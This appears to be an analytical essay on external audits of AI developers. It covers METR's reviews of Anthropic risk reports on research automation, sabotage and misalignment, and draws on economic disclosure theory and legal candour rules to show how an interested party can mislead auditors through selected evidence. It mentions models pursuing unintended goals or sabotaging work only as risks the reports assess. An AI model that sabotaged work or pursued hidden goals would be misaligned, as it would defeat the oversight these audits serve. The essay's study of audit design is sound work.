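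One answer in sixteen changes the result very little, but the report's original sentence was inaccurate, and METR classed the inaccuracy as a significant issue. METR then wrote a second version of its review without this criticism, because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. It recommends the first version to readers.

METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's inference from "no full automation" to "low risk". AI could greatly speed up research while people were still in charge of it. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while humans only set the overall direction. Anthropic's argument did not cover this possibility, although its own recommendations for the industry define the danger as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic judged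 that its models did not meet that definition, but its evidence was mostly about full automation.

The company had some evidence about acceleration. It tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady. The surveyed staff also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR's doubts about self-reports apply to these estimates too, and doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double a laboratory's progress. Even so, the estimates are a poor basis for ruling out a large acceleration.

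METR could find this gap by reading closely, because the missing possibility fell within a conclusion Anthropic had stated. METR did not investigate the proxy step deeply because it lacked the expertise. It thought AI research would probably be automated earlier than research in other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally with evidence. A conclusion about research in every field therefore depended on a link that Anthropic had not argued for and METR had not tested.

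METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it also considered other evidence: its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR had reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model. In that review, it admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

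This outside evidence is more useful for some questions than for others. By May, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months, and if it could run a whole scientific field by itself, someone would probably have noticed. Acceleration inside an AI company is much harder for the public to see, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence against it. The evidence from public use also came too late for anyone deciding whether to release the model.

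METR's acceptance of the conclusion on other grounds also affected its grades, because it made even a serious flaw in Anthropic's argument unlikely to count as critical. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have called some of the flaws critical if the answers had not reassured it. Anyone who reads only the grades will therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

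### The same argument before a judge

If Anthropic had to prove its conclusion in an American court with the February report as its evidence, the judge could find that evidence inadequate even if the opponent overlooked the report's weaknesses. A party with the burden of proof can lose because its own evidence is too weak, even when the other side offers none.

The missing survey answer would probably have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not told METR about it in correspondence about the survey. In court, Anthropic's opponent would have had to demand the replies in discovery. Judges may question witnesses themselves, but a judge in this case would have had little reason to ask about a missing answer, since Anthropic's report accounted for all 16 participants.

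Acceleration is a harder case. A judge may notice that a premise doesn't support a conclusion, and could reject Anthropic's argument because a model that falls short of full automation might still be dangerous. That would only test the case Anthropic had made. But a judge who ordered an inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would be acting much like the Fourth Circuit in *Margolin*, which sent a case back for fact-finding that neither side had requested.

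The court could have made very little use of the outside evidence. Judges can accept facts without formal proof only if they are beyond reasonable dispute, which METR's test results are not, and the people who decide a case are not allowed to run their own experiments. The juror who visited the scene in Sweeney's case was removed from the jury for it. METR did much the same thing when it ran its own tests of Opus 4.6, but it was right to do so.

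So the court would have had good reason to rule against Anthropic, even though Anthropic's conclusion was true if METR is right. METR's procedure is clearly better for finding out whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. The court's procedure would be more useful for deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report, because a developer with a poor argument would lose even when its conclusion was correct. METR partly made up for this weakness in its own procedure by publishing its opinion of the evidence separately from its opinion of the conclusion.

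### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic structured the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings more formally, around eight main claims. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The claims include that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. The analysis focuses mainly on two models, Mythos 5 and one identified only as Model 2.

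The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is that Anthropic has thought adequately about how things could go wrong. Once a developer has made such a claim, a reviewer can raise a neglected danger as a flaw in the report's own argument. But Anthropic also chose which considerations to list as outside the section's scope.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section in October and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced its employee-like access. Because the reviewers worked only from the company's report, Anthropic had chosen the risks, the models, the date and all of the evidence. METR added its judgement of the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

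That is close to the result in May, but the agreement provides less assurance. In May, METR could cite its own tests and months of public use. In October, doubts about the report's methods also applied to the main grounds for agreeing with it.

### Who should set the criteria

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, instead of validating the approaches a company has chosen, and to adjust the scope as issues emerge. They also want protection against gaming, since a developer that knows exactly how it will be measured can prepare for the measurement. And they want audits to consider the whole company, because an auditor who studies only one component can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. A review that follows a developer's division of its risks into sections can easily make that mistake. The May review supports their position, since METR made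 its most important point by refusing to treat full automation as the only thing that mattered.

The arguments for agreeing the scope with the developer are comparability, fairness and cost. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. This is true, but separate agreements with each developer contribute to the problem. Comparing companies requires a common question, which no single developer should set. METR used a common question for the Frontier Risk Report, which covered the same four weeks at all four companies.

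Fairness is a better argument for some involvement by the developer. A company can reasonably object if an auditor changes the test halfway through or misunderstands a system that is new to it. Brundage and colleagues would address this with a standardised process and structured opportunities for companies to correct factual errors. Something similar happened in the October review, where Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology after hearing from Anthropic, without changing any of their conclusions. Alito argued in *Greenlaw* that the remedy for surprise is a chance to respond. Fairness requires giving the developer that chance, but not letting it decide what the auditor may ask.

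Cost is the most serious of the three. As the Forum points out, thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power. Each additional question may also require the developer to find and protect more confidential material. A small nonprofit has to limit how many questions it answers, and an agreed scope lets both sides plan the work. But an auditor can point out an unanswered question with little effort, even when answering it is beyond the budget. In May, METR explained in one paragraph that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In November, after obtaining far more access, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

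## What can be learned from evidence chosen by an interested party

Even with a well-chosen question, an auditor has to answer it largely from evidence the developer supplies. That evidence can be entirely accurate and still mislead, because the developer may decide which results to show, whether to show any, and which tests to run. Economists have worked out how much a careful reader can learn in each case, and most of their answers depend on how much the reader knows about what the other side left out.

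### Five clean results out of twenty

Suppose a developer has built a safeguard to stop an AI model from explaining how to make a weapon. An auditor thinks the safeguard fails either 2% or 30% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The developer tests the safeguard 20 times and gives the auditor the records of five tests. The safeguard held in all five.

The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if the safeguard is good divided by the chance if the safeguard is bad. If the auditor drew the five records at random, the chance that all five would be clean is 0.98^5, or about 90%, for the good safeguard and 0.7^5, or about 17%, for the bad one. The ratio is about 5.4, so an auditor who started at even odds would become 84% confident that the safeguard is good.

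If the developer picked the five and wanted them all to be clean, it needed only five clean results among the 20 tests. Even the bad safeguard produces 14 clean results on average, and the chance that it produces fewer than five is about 6 in a million. The developer could therefore almost certainly have shown five clean results whether the safeguard was good or bad. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the auditor should stay at even odds.

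The problem shrinks as the developer has to show more of the tests:

| Clean results shown, out of 20 tests | Likelihood ratio if the auditor draws them at random | Likelihood ratio if the developer picks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 29 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 156 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 427 | 28 |
| 20 | 837 | 837 |

Eighteen clean results are good evidence even when the developer picks them, but only if the auditor knows there were 20 tests. A developer that can keep testing and discard the failures can collect as many clean results as it likes. With the bad safeguard, it would need about seven tests on average to get five clean results, and about 29 to get 20. The table's figures also depend on the tests being independent. Twenty variations on one method of attack may provide little more evidence than a single test.

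*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman has many pieces of data about a product but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. This sceptical rule is useful when results come as scores. If a developer runs 20 tests, each scored out of 100, and shows its five best results, the lowest of which is 62, the auditor learns that the other fifteen scored 62 or below. But if each result is only "clean" or "failed" and the five shown are clean, the auditor learns only that each of the others was clean or failed, which was already obvious. An auditor who can't choose the sample should at least ask for scores and the total number of tests.

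An AAL-2 audit, which repeats a sample of the developer's tests, is closer to the middle column of the table, provided the auditor chooses the sample.

### Why silence can be bad news

A developer can also show the auditor nothing. Under strict conditions, this should not help it, because a sceptical auditor will treat silence as a sign of bad results, and every developer whose results are better than the auditor assumes will then disclose them. Economists call this unravelling.

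*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, uses students' grade averages, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, to show how an employer's guesses about silent students can lead them to disclose. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal their averages. An employer will guess that the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs too. Once they do, the guess for the silent students falls to 2.45, and the students just above that figure have a reason to reveal theirs. The process continues until even the weakest students gain nothing by staying silent.

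Milgrom proved the result for the salesman and the buyer, and acknowledged that the economist Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument. If the result held for AI audits, a developer with mediocre test results would volunteer them so that nobody mistook it for a developer with terrible ones, and an auditor would hardly need the power to demand documents.

The proof needs several assumptions, however. The salesman can withhold data but cannot lie about it, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law punishes false advertising. Disclosure costs nothing. The buyer knows that the salesman always wants to sell more, and thinks carefully about why he might withhold something. The buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom admitted that this last assumption was extreme, since it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported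 everything I know."

Disclosure is costly for AI developers, who have trade secrets to protect and staff whose time is expensive. Smith's notes show how such a cost stops the unravelling partway. Suppose a safeguard's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the auditor rates the safeguard at its expected quality given the evidence. Let disclosure cost the developer c on the same scale. If every developer with quality below a threshold T stays silent, their average quality is T/2. A developer at the threshold gets T − c by disclosing and T/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives T = 2c.

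With a disclosure cost of 0.1, every developer with quality below 0.2 stays silent. If a secure way of sharing the evidence reduced the cost to 0.02, only those below 0.04 would. Developers often cite confidentiality as a reason to limit access, and in this calculation it is also a reason to make access more secure. Until the cost of disclosure is low, an auditor can't treat every refusal as an admission of serious danger, because although the silent developers in the example are worse than average, some are only a little worse than those that disclosed.

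### When the auditor cannot tell whether evidence exists

Unravelling also fails if the developer might have nothing to show. Dye (1985) sought to explain in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when disclosing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether a manager has the information, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

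Suppose again that the safeguard's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that disclosure is free. With probability p, the developer has evidence that reveals the exact quality. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. The developer wants the highest possible rating.

Every silent developer gets the same rating, because the auditor can't tell them apart. Call that rating t. A developer with evidence of quality above t will show it, and one with evidence of quality below t will stay silent. For the auditor's rating to be accurate on average, t must equal the average quality of all the silent developers. They include:

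- developers without evidence, who make up 1 − p of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2;
- developers hiding evidence of quality below t, who make up pt of all developers and have an average quality of t/2.

Averaging over both groups gives

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p. It becomes simpler if s stands for √(1 − p). Then 1 − p is s², and p is 1 − s², or (1 − s)(1 + s), so

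t = s(1 − s) / [(1 − s)(1 + s)] = s / (1 + s)

If p is 0.75, then s is 0.5 and t is 1/3. If p is 0.96, then s is 0.2 and t is 1/6. The share of developers who stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, equals s, and the share of silent developers who are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that the developer holds evidence (p) | Quality below which it stays silent (t) | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
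|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

In this example, the auditor's rating for silence is correct on average, but it is far too high for the worst developers. When p is 0.75, a developer that knows its safeguard is worthless gets a rating of 1/3 by staying silent. Such silence lowers the rating of developers that really have no evidence, which also get 1/3 although their average quality is 1/2.

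Mandatory testing raises p and so reduces the room for silence, but the improvement is slow. Halving the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6 requires cutting the share of developers without evidence from 25% to 4%. Even when 99% of developers have evidence, those with the worst 9% of safeguards can still stay silent and pass for developers who have none.

If a reliable test log shows that a developer ran a particular test, the developer can no longer claim to have no results, and p becomes 1 for that developer. The log wouldn't have to contain the results, because unravelling applies again once the auditor knows they exist. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a compatible result for companies. The more likely investors are to know whether a company has received information, the lower the threshold below which it stays silent. Courts can go further than an auditor with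 a log, because they may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that missing evidence would have hurt the party who failed to produce it.

The cost of testing is a reason to make it mandatory as well as logged. Smith points out that when disclosure is costly, a company would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing anything. Investors already allow for what silence means, so disclosure adds a cost without raising the company's price on average. Similarly, a developer that cares only about its average rating gains nothing from running an expensive safety test, and may prefer not to know the result. A log of voluntary tests would then be accurate but have very few entries.

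Real companies disclose more than these calculations predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they delay. AI developers may have similar motives. Anthropic, for example, told METR about the missing survey answer, although this weakened the company's evidence. The theory is more useful for identifying what an auditor cannot rely on than for predicting what a particular company will do.

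### Honest results from a test the developer designed

A developer that logs every test and reports every result can still decide what to test and how. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much an interested party can gain from that choice alone. In their main example, a prosecutor must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but decides which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The numbers in this example apply equally well to an AI audit.

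Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe. The developer and the auditor both know this, but neither knows whether a particular model is safe. The auditor will approve a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The auditor would therefore approve no models without a test, and only the 30 safe ones with a perfect test.

The developer can get more models approved by using a less accurate test. Suppose every safe model passes, and so do 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, the 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass, so 60 pass in total. A model that passes is as likely to be safe as not, which is enough for the auditor to approve it. The auditor therefore approves 60 models despite knowing that only 30 are safe, how the test works, and why the developer chose it.

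The auditor's reasoning is correct at every step. Probability theory requires only that the auditor's average confidence after the test equal the confidence before it, and here it does: 60% of models end up at 50% confidence and 40% at zero, for an average of 30%. The developer gains by choosing a test that distributes this confidence so that as many models as possible are approved. Confidence above 50% after a pass wouldn't help the developer, because the auditor already approves models at 50%. Any confidence remaining after a failure wouldn't help either, because the auditor would still reject the model. The developer's best test is therefore one that a safe model never fails and an unsafe model often passes.

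The developer's test does not help the auditor make more correct decisions, even though a failure proves that a model is unsafe. Of the 100 models, 70 are unsafe, so an auditor who rejected them all without testing would be right 70 times. An auditor who rejects the 40 models that fail the test and approves the 60 that pass is also right 70 times, because all 40 rejections are correct but only 30 of the approvals are.

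A stricter standard for approval removes most of the developer's advantage. If the auditor requires 90% confidence that a model is safe, the developer can get only about 3 of the 70 unsafe models approved, and the auditor approves about 33 models in total instead of the 60 approved at even odds. At 99%, the auditor approves barely more than the 30 safe ones. Even odds would be a reckless standard for a model that might cause a catastrophe, so the example exaggerates the danger for audits with a demanding standard. It is more relevant to an auditor who never states how much confidence a favourable conclusion requires.

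The auditor also has to know how often unsafe models pass, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in AI safety. Drug testers can give a test to patients whose condition they know, but nobody has a large collection of advanced models known to be dangerous. If the auditor thinks 1/7 of unsafe models pass when the true figure is 3/7, a pass will leave the auditor 75% confident that a model is safe when the chance is only 50%.

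Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption of honest reporting is less restrictive than it looks. They point out that in *Brady v. Maryland* the Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and that medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. They also prove that the outcome is the same if the interested party may hide results, as long as the other side knows which test it ran and can verify what it reports. The party then discloses its results because the other side would assume that anything withheld was unfavourable. A developer that privately tries several versions of a test and reports only one does not meet these conditions, so the auditor faces the same problem as with the five clean results out of 20.

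The design of a question can also limit what can be learned from honest answers. In Anthropic's staff survey, the lowest answer covered everything below 50%, so the results don't distinguish between values below that. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the scale to get a reassuring result, but the scale loses the same information whatever the reason for choosing it.

### What an opponent adds

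Judges usually hear from at least two interested parties, and many people assume that competition between them brings out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this assumption for parties who can withhold evidence but not falsify it. They found that a well-informed decision maker who understands the parties' motives may not need competition. If the decision maker is poorly informed or naive, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack of knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

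Suppose the safeguard in the first example is bad, and the 20 tests produced 14 clean results and six failures. A naive judge who hears only from the developer sees only clean results and concludes that the safeguard is good. An opponent with access to all 20 records would show the judge the six failures. The developer would have to respond with all 14 clean results, so the judge would see the complete record without needing to suspect that anything was missing. Each clean result multiplies the odds that the safeguard is good by 1.4, and each failure divides them by 15. A judge who starts at even odds should end up at about 100,000 to 1 against the safeguard being good.

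This works only because the opponent has the records. An opponent who had seen only the same five clean results as the judge could warn that the other side might have selected them, but a sceptical judge would already know that. Adversarial procedure therefore depends heavily on discovery, and a critic without such access to records would add much less to an AI audit.

The parties must also want different things. If two developers examined each other's models, each would have a reason to expose weaknesses found only in its rival's models, but little reason to publicise a danger common to both, since a stricter rule in response would burden them equally.

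Milgrom and Roberts consider evidence that the parties already hold, but someone has to find it first. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether one neutral investigator or two opposed advocates will search harder. They assume that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so rewards can depend only on the decision that follows.

Suppose there may be evidence for approving a model and evidence for banning it, and that a search for either kind succeeds 60% of the time. The decision maker acts on the evidence if only one kind turns up, and otherwise leaves things as they are. A neutral investigator who is rewarded whenever the evidence leads to action has a 60% chance of a reward after searching for one kind. That chance falls to 48% if the investigator does the extra work of searching for both, because the second search may turn up evidence that cancels the first.

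Two advocates don't have this problem. If both search, each wins 24% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins, so each has a reason to search. If searches succeeded only 30% of the time, a neutral investigator could still have a reason to do both searches, but would need a larger reward than either advocate. The second search would raise the investigator's chance of being paid by 12 percentage points, while each advocate's search would raise that advocate's chance by 21 points. But advocates will hide whatever hurts their side, so the arrangement depends on the other advocate finding it.

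The case for using advocates is weaker when the investigator's reward does not depend on the decision, as with METR's unpaid assessments. But an auditor who needs the developer's permission for future audits may still have a stake in the verdict. Such an auditor has a weak incentive to look for evidence against the developer, and most AI audits have no opposing advocate to look for it instead.

Competition can also affect the design of tests. In the example with 60 approvals out of 100, suppose a rival wants the auditor to reject as many models as possible and can run any test it likes. It could design a test that proves the safety of just one of the 30 safe models that passed. The remaining 59 would include 29 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, slightly worse than even odds, so the auditor would reject them all and approvals would fall from 60 to one. The developer would then want a more precise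 test to get some of the 59 approved. This process continues as long as either side could gain by revealing more, so it ends only when the auditor knows which models are safe.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove a more general version of this result. When each party can run any test, including one that builds on another party's test, more competition tends to reveal more information. But Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that when the parties' choice of tests is limited, competition can increase or decrease the information revealed. They identify the exact condition under which competing parties never reveal less than they would by colluding, which is roughly that each party can add any further information on its own, whatever the others do. An outside critic who can only send questions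 to a finished model is far from meeting this condition.

Laboratory results are consistent with the benefits of competition but suggest that the theory is too optimistic. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two participants playing interested parties revealed more in total than one did. The first of the two ran tests that were less noisy than those of a participant acting alone, and the decision-maker earned more. But the two still didn't reveal everything.

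### How people read silence in experiments

Unravelling depends on the reader assuming the worst, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then had to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

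In theory, receivers should infer from silence that the sender has a 1. A sender with a 5 will report it, so silence rules out 5. A sender with a 4 then has the highest number left and will report it too, and the same reasoning applies to 3 and 2. But if receivers respond to silence by guessing, say, 2.5, senders with a 2 do better by staying silent.

The players behaved more like this second case. Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Their decisions to withhold closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, both in their guesses and in their stated beliefs, so senders weren't making a mistake when they withheld bad numbers.

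A similar error by an auditor would do more damage than the uncertainty in Dye's explanation. Suppose the auditor treats silence as uninformative and gives every silent developer the average rating of 1/2. Every developer with evidence of quality below 1/2 will then stay silent. If all developers hold evidence, the silent ones have an average quality of 1/4, half of what the auditor believes. Making tests mandatory would not help, because the disclosure threshold stays at 1/2 however many developers hold evidence.

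Professional auditors are probably more suspicious than the receivers in a laboratory game. They can also ask the developer questions, as METR did about the survey, which the receivers could not. But Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback, and auditors usually lack feedback too. An auditor who reads a risk report and never learns what the developer left out cannot discover that they were too trusting. METR's staff inside Anthropic can more easily find out, since they can compare what the company reports with what its employees know.

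## When no opponent is present

In an American trial, each side has the job of finding what the other left out. In the oven case, the manufacturer's lawyer can raise the missed deadline, call the repairer as a witness, or ask the bakery's expert on the stand why she never tested the thermostat. The lawyer does this to win, but the judge learns things the bakery had no reason to mention.

In an ordinary AI audit, nobody has the job of opposing the developer. METR did some of this work in its May review, but it also had to reach a verdict, and it graded more leniently because it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. An opponent would have had no reason to be lenient. This kind of audit is therefore less like a trial than an ex parte proceeding, a hearing at which only one side appears. American law applies different rules to these hearings than to trials.

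### What the law asks of the only side present

In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer may keep quiet about facts that hurt the client. If the bakery's lawyer knows what the repairer saw, the lawyer can leave the manufacturer to find it out. But the lawyer may not lie or offer evidence known to be false, and must tell the judge about a directly adverse precedent that the other side missed.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) reverses this when one side is absent. Nebraska's version, in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, requires the lawyer to reveal all known material facts that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". The official comment gives the example of a temporary restraining order, which a judge may grant in an emergency before the other side has heard about it. The judge must still treat the absent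 party justly, but *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge as "wholly dependent" on the lawyer who turns up.

The North Carolina State Bar limited this duty in *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1*. It decided that a lawyer appearing before an administrative law judge did not have to submit a physician's letter that hurt the client's claim for Social Security disability benefits. Nobody argues for the government at those hearings, but the agency compiles a file beforehand and the judge may investigate, so the Bar did not count the hearing as ex parte. On this reasoning, the duty depends on whether the judge has another source of facts. An auditor who can run tests and question staff is in roughly the same position as the disability judge. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to work from in October, so they were closer to a judge considering a restraining order and had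 a stronger claim to full disclosure.

Rule 3.3(d) does not help either kind of auditor, because it governs lawyers before tribunals. METR has tried to get similar disclosure by agreement. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR used an assurance checklist, in which an auditor lists assumptions for a developer to confirm or deny in writing. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. If Anthropic truthfully confirmed this, METR would know about as much on that one subject as a judge is entitled to know under Rule 3.3(d). Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR was unable to publish the answers.

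Patent applications are one-sided too. An examiner decides whether an invention is new, usually without hearing from the competitors who would have to work around the patent. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.56 Duty to disclose information material to patentability*, therefore imposes a duty of candour on the inventors, their lawyers and everyone else substantively involved. They must disclose known information that would make a claim unpatentable or that is inconsistent with a position they take in arguing for the patent. An applicant who breaks the duty in bad faith gets no patent. The inconsistency test would suit AI audits. It would have covered the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey, because that answer was inconsistent with the company's published result.

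Patent examiners make little use of the references that applicants give them. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, tested the assumption that examiners rely on these references. According to 271 Patent Blog (2010), which summarised a draft, applicants had supplied only 12.7% of the references that examiners used to reject claims, and examiners had supplied 87.2%. Examiners used 2.9% of the foreign patents that applicants submitted. These figures don't show that applicants were hiding things, since applicants may have worded their claims to avoid the earlier inventions they knew about, and examiners may simply trust their own searches more. An auditor who reads only what the developer discloses has no equivalent of the examiner's search, which produced most of the grounds for rejection.

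Opposing parties can also come to want the same outcome. When a class action settles, the lawyers for the class want their fee and the defendant wants the case to end, so both ask the judge to approve the deal. Because most of the people it binds are absent, Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to hold a hearing and find the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge must consider whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length and what the lawyers will earn. Both sides must reveal any side agreements, class members may object, and nobody may pay an objector to withdraw without the judge's approval. An auditor and a developer who have agreed on the scope of an audit also share an interest in finishing it, but the people whom the model might harm had no part in that agreement, and nobody in a judge's position has to approve it.

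Congress has provided for outside advocates in some national security surveillance cases. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the FBI may wiretap or search people suspected of acting for a foreign power, and it normally hears only from the government. Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the court has kept a list of at least five outside advocates. A judge must appoint one when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the judge finds that inappropriate, and may appoint one in other cases. This system does little about factual errors, because an application can be wrong about the facts without raising a novel or significant question of law.

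### How well candour worked in the surveillance court

In most surveillance applications, the judges therefore rely on the government's candour. They also get little help from later challenges. A defendant can often contest an ordinary search warrant at trial, but surveillance orders are generally not tested that way.

The court complained in 2000 about errors in 75 applications, and the FBI responded the next year with the Woods Procedures. The agent in charge of a case must assemble a file with a supporting document for each factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form affirming that they have checked every statement. The stated standard is that applications be "scrupulously accurate". METR's checklist was less demanding, since METR asked only for an answer and a brief explanation.

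In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Using the report's table, emptywheel's *It Turns Out Carter Page Was Not Special* (2020) counts 8 claims without support in the file in the first application and 16 in the last. The FBI had also left out a fact in Page's favour, that another government agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. This was relevant to the contacts with Russian intelligence officers that the FBI was presenting as suspicious.

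The inspector general's staff then checked whether the Page case was unusual. They visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from the more than 700 that those offices had made over five years. Horowitz (2020) reported in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* that the FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29, and for three of those did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, with an average of about 20 each and a maximum of about 65.

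The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final count. After reviewing the 29 applications again with the FBI, the department reported 209 errors to the court, an average of about seven per application. In another 209 instances, the file lacked support for a statement, but the FBI later found that support elsewhere. In an inventory of more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to 2020, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file.

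Most of the 209 errors were small, such as wrong dates and loose paraphrases. The department judged four of them material, meaning they could have influenced the judge, and concluded that none had undermined the court's decisions. In one of the four, an application stated that the target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. These judgements deserve some caution because the office that decides whether an error is material also files the applications. The sample was also not random, so the averages may not hold for the FBI as a whole.

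More importantly, the auditors did not look for omissions. They checked whether the file supported what the application stated, but a file can support every statement in an application that leaves out the best evidence in the target's favour. An opponent would present that evidence, and it is the main thing Rule 3.3(d) requires a lawyer to reveal. The audit shows that the FBI often broke its rules on accuracy, but not how often it left out something important, as it had with Page.

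The FBI and the Justice Department already had people checking applications. Horowitz examined 34 of their internal reviews, which covered 42 applications and found about 390 issues in 39 of them, roughly half as many per application as his own staff found. Some of the difference was to be expected, because the internal reviewers gave field offices advance notice and let them gather supporting documents from anywhere. None of these issues had been classed as material. About 250 came from reviews by FBI lawyers in the field, but FBI headquarters tracked those reports only to confirm that the offices had done the reviews.

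Renewals made the problem worse. The FBI must renew a surveillance order every 90 days, and its policy is to recheck old statements each time, but some agents said they checked only the new ones. In one case, errors from the first application reappeared in every renewal. AI developers that update their risk reports every few months, and reuse much of the text, could easily carry over old errors in the same way.

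### Experiments with and without an opponent

The surveillance reviews cannot show what an opponent would have added, because there was no comparison group. Experiments can, though the settings are artificial.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. A man had stabbed a friend who had knocked him down, and the question was whether he had acted in self-defence. The students used points to buy facts, each costing more than the one before, then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who represented one of the two men and earned more if he won. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student also learned whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The experimenters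 controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found were favourable.

Partisans searched harder only when the evidence was going against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. Otherwise there was no reliable difference. The two lawyers together also gave the judge about the same number of distinct facts, between 18 and 20, whatever their roles. What changed was the mix. Suppose the first man's lawyer is the partisan in a mixed pair:

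| Lawyers | Share of facts favouring the first man when 75% of those found did | When 50% did | When 25% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | About 75% | About 50% | About 25% |
| One partisan, one neutral | 88% | 60% | 33% |
| Both partisan | 64% | 50% | 36% |

The middle row is the closest to an AI audit, with the developer as the partisan and the auditor as the neutral lawyer. An opponent made the most difference when the evidence mostly favoured the partisan. A quarter of the facts found were then unfavourable, but unfavourable facts made up only 12% of what a partisan and a neutral lawyer presented. With two partisans the share was 36%, which overstated the weaker side's case. When the evidence was mostly unfavourable, replacing the neutral lawyer with a second partisan hardly mattered (33% and 36%), because the losing partisan found more favourable facts in either case. An opponent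 would therefore be most useful in audits where the developer's evidence looks reassuring.

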